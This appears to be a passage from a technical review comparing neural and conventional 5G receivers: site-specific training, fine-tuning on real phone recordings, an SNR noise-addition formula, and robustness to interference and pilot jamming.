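| Conventional | 15.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Neural, standard channels | 9.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Neural, model of the corridor | 23.9 | 16.2 | 3.7 |

With no attacker, the neural receiver trained on standard channels did worse than the conventional one at all three positions. The one trained on the corridor model performed best at all five positions. A receiver trained in simulation can therefore work very well on hardware if the simulation resembles the site. But the training channels may not explain the whole difference, because Chen and colleagues used the original neural receiver for one comparison and their own training schedule for the other.

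Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*, recorded signals from commercial phones in a laboratory, on an office floor and on a drone flying at up to 15 metres per second, then ran neural and conventional receivers on the recordings. Before fine-tuning, the smaller version of their neural receiver made more block errors in the laboratory than a good conventional receiver. Fine-tuning on real signals cut its errors by about half, and the improvement carried over to another phone model and to the other sites. They warn that training and testing only on synthetic data can give overly optimistic results.

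Their recordings may under-represent interference. To train on a failed block, they needed to know which bits the phone had sent, and they got these from a later successful retransmission. If persistent interference also ruined the retransmissions, they couldn't use the block for training.

Their method would still suit a test of robustness. To measure performance at lower SNRs, Baytekin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the recordings. If γ is the original SNR and α is the power of the added noise relative to the total received power, the new SNR is

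γ / [1 + α(γ + 1)]

The recordings had an SNR of about 7 dB, or a ratio of 5, so adding noise with a tenth of the received power lowers the SNR to about 5 dB. Replacing that noise with recorded interference or a PGD perturbation of equal power would show how a receiver handles each on real signals, before anyone transmits an attack. This test would also avoid some assumptions of purely simulated benchmarks. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, for example, assumes perfect timing and frequency synchronisation in all 16 of its scenarios.

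A review by Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, calls robustness a key unsettled issue for neural receivers. Engineers can calculate how a conventional receiver performs under a given channel model, but it is much harder to characterise how a neural network behaves when conditions differ from its training, or to know in advance which changes it will tolerate. Neural receivers are not always fragile, though. In one example in the review, a neural receiver needed less than 0.3 dB more SNR at a speed of 100 metres per second than at 10, while a conventional receiver had an error floor at the higher speed.

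New pilot designs could also change how vulnerable these receivers are to jamming. Shafi and colleagues suggest using a neural receiver's better performance to send fewer pilots and more data. In the simple theory for conventional receivers, halving the number of pilots makes a pilot jammer with fixed energy about four times as effective. Shafi and colleagues also describe designs that add a weak pilot to the data in every cell, so a jammer would have no separate pilot cells to target.
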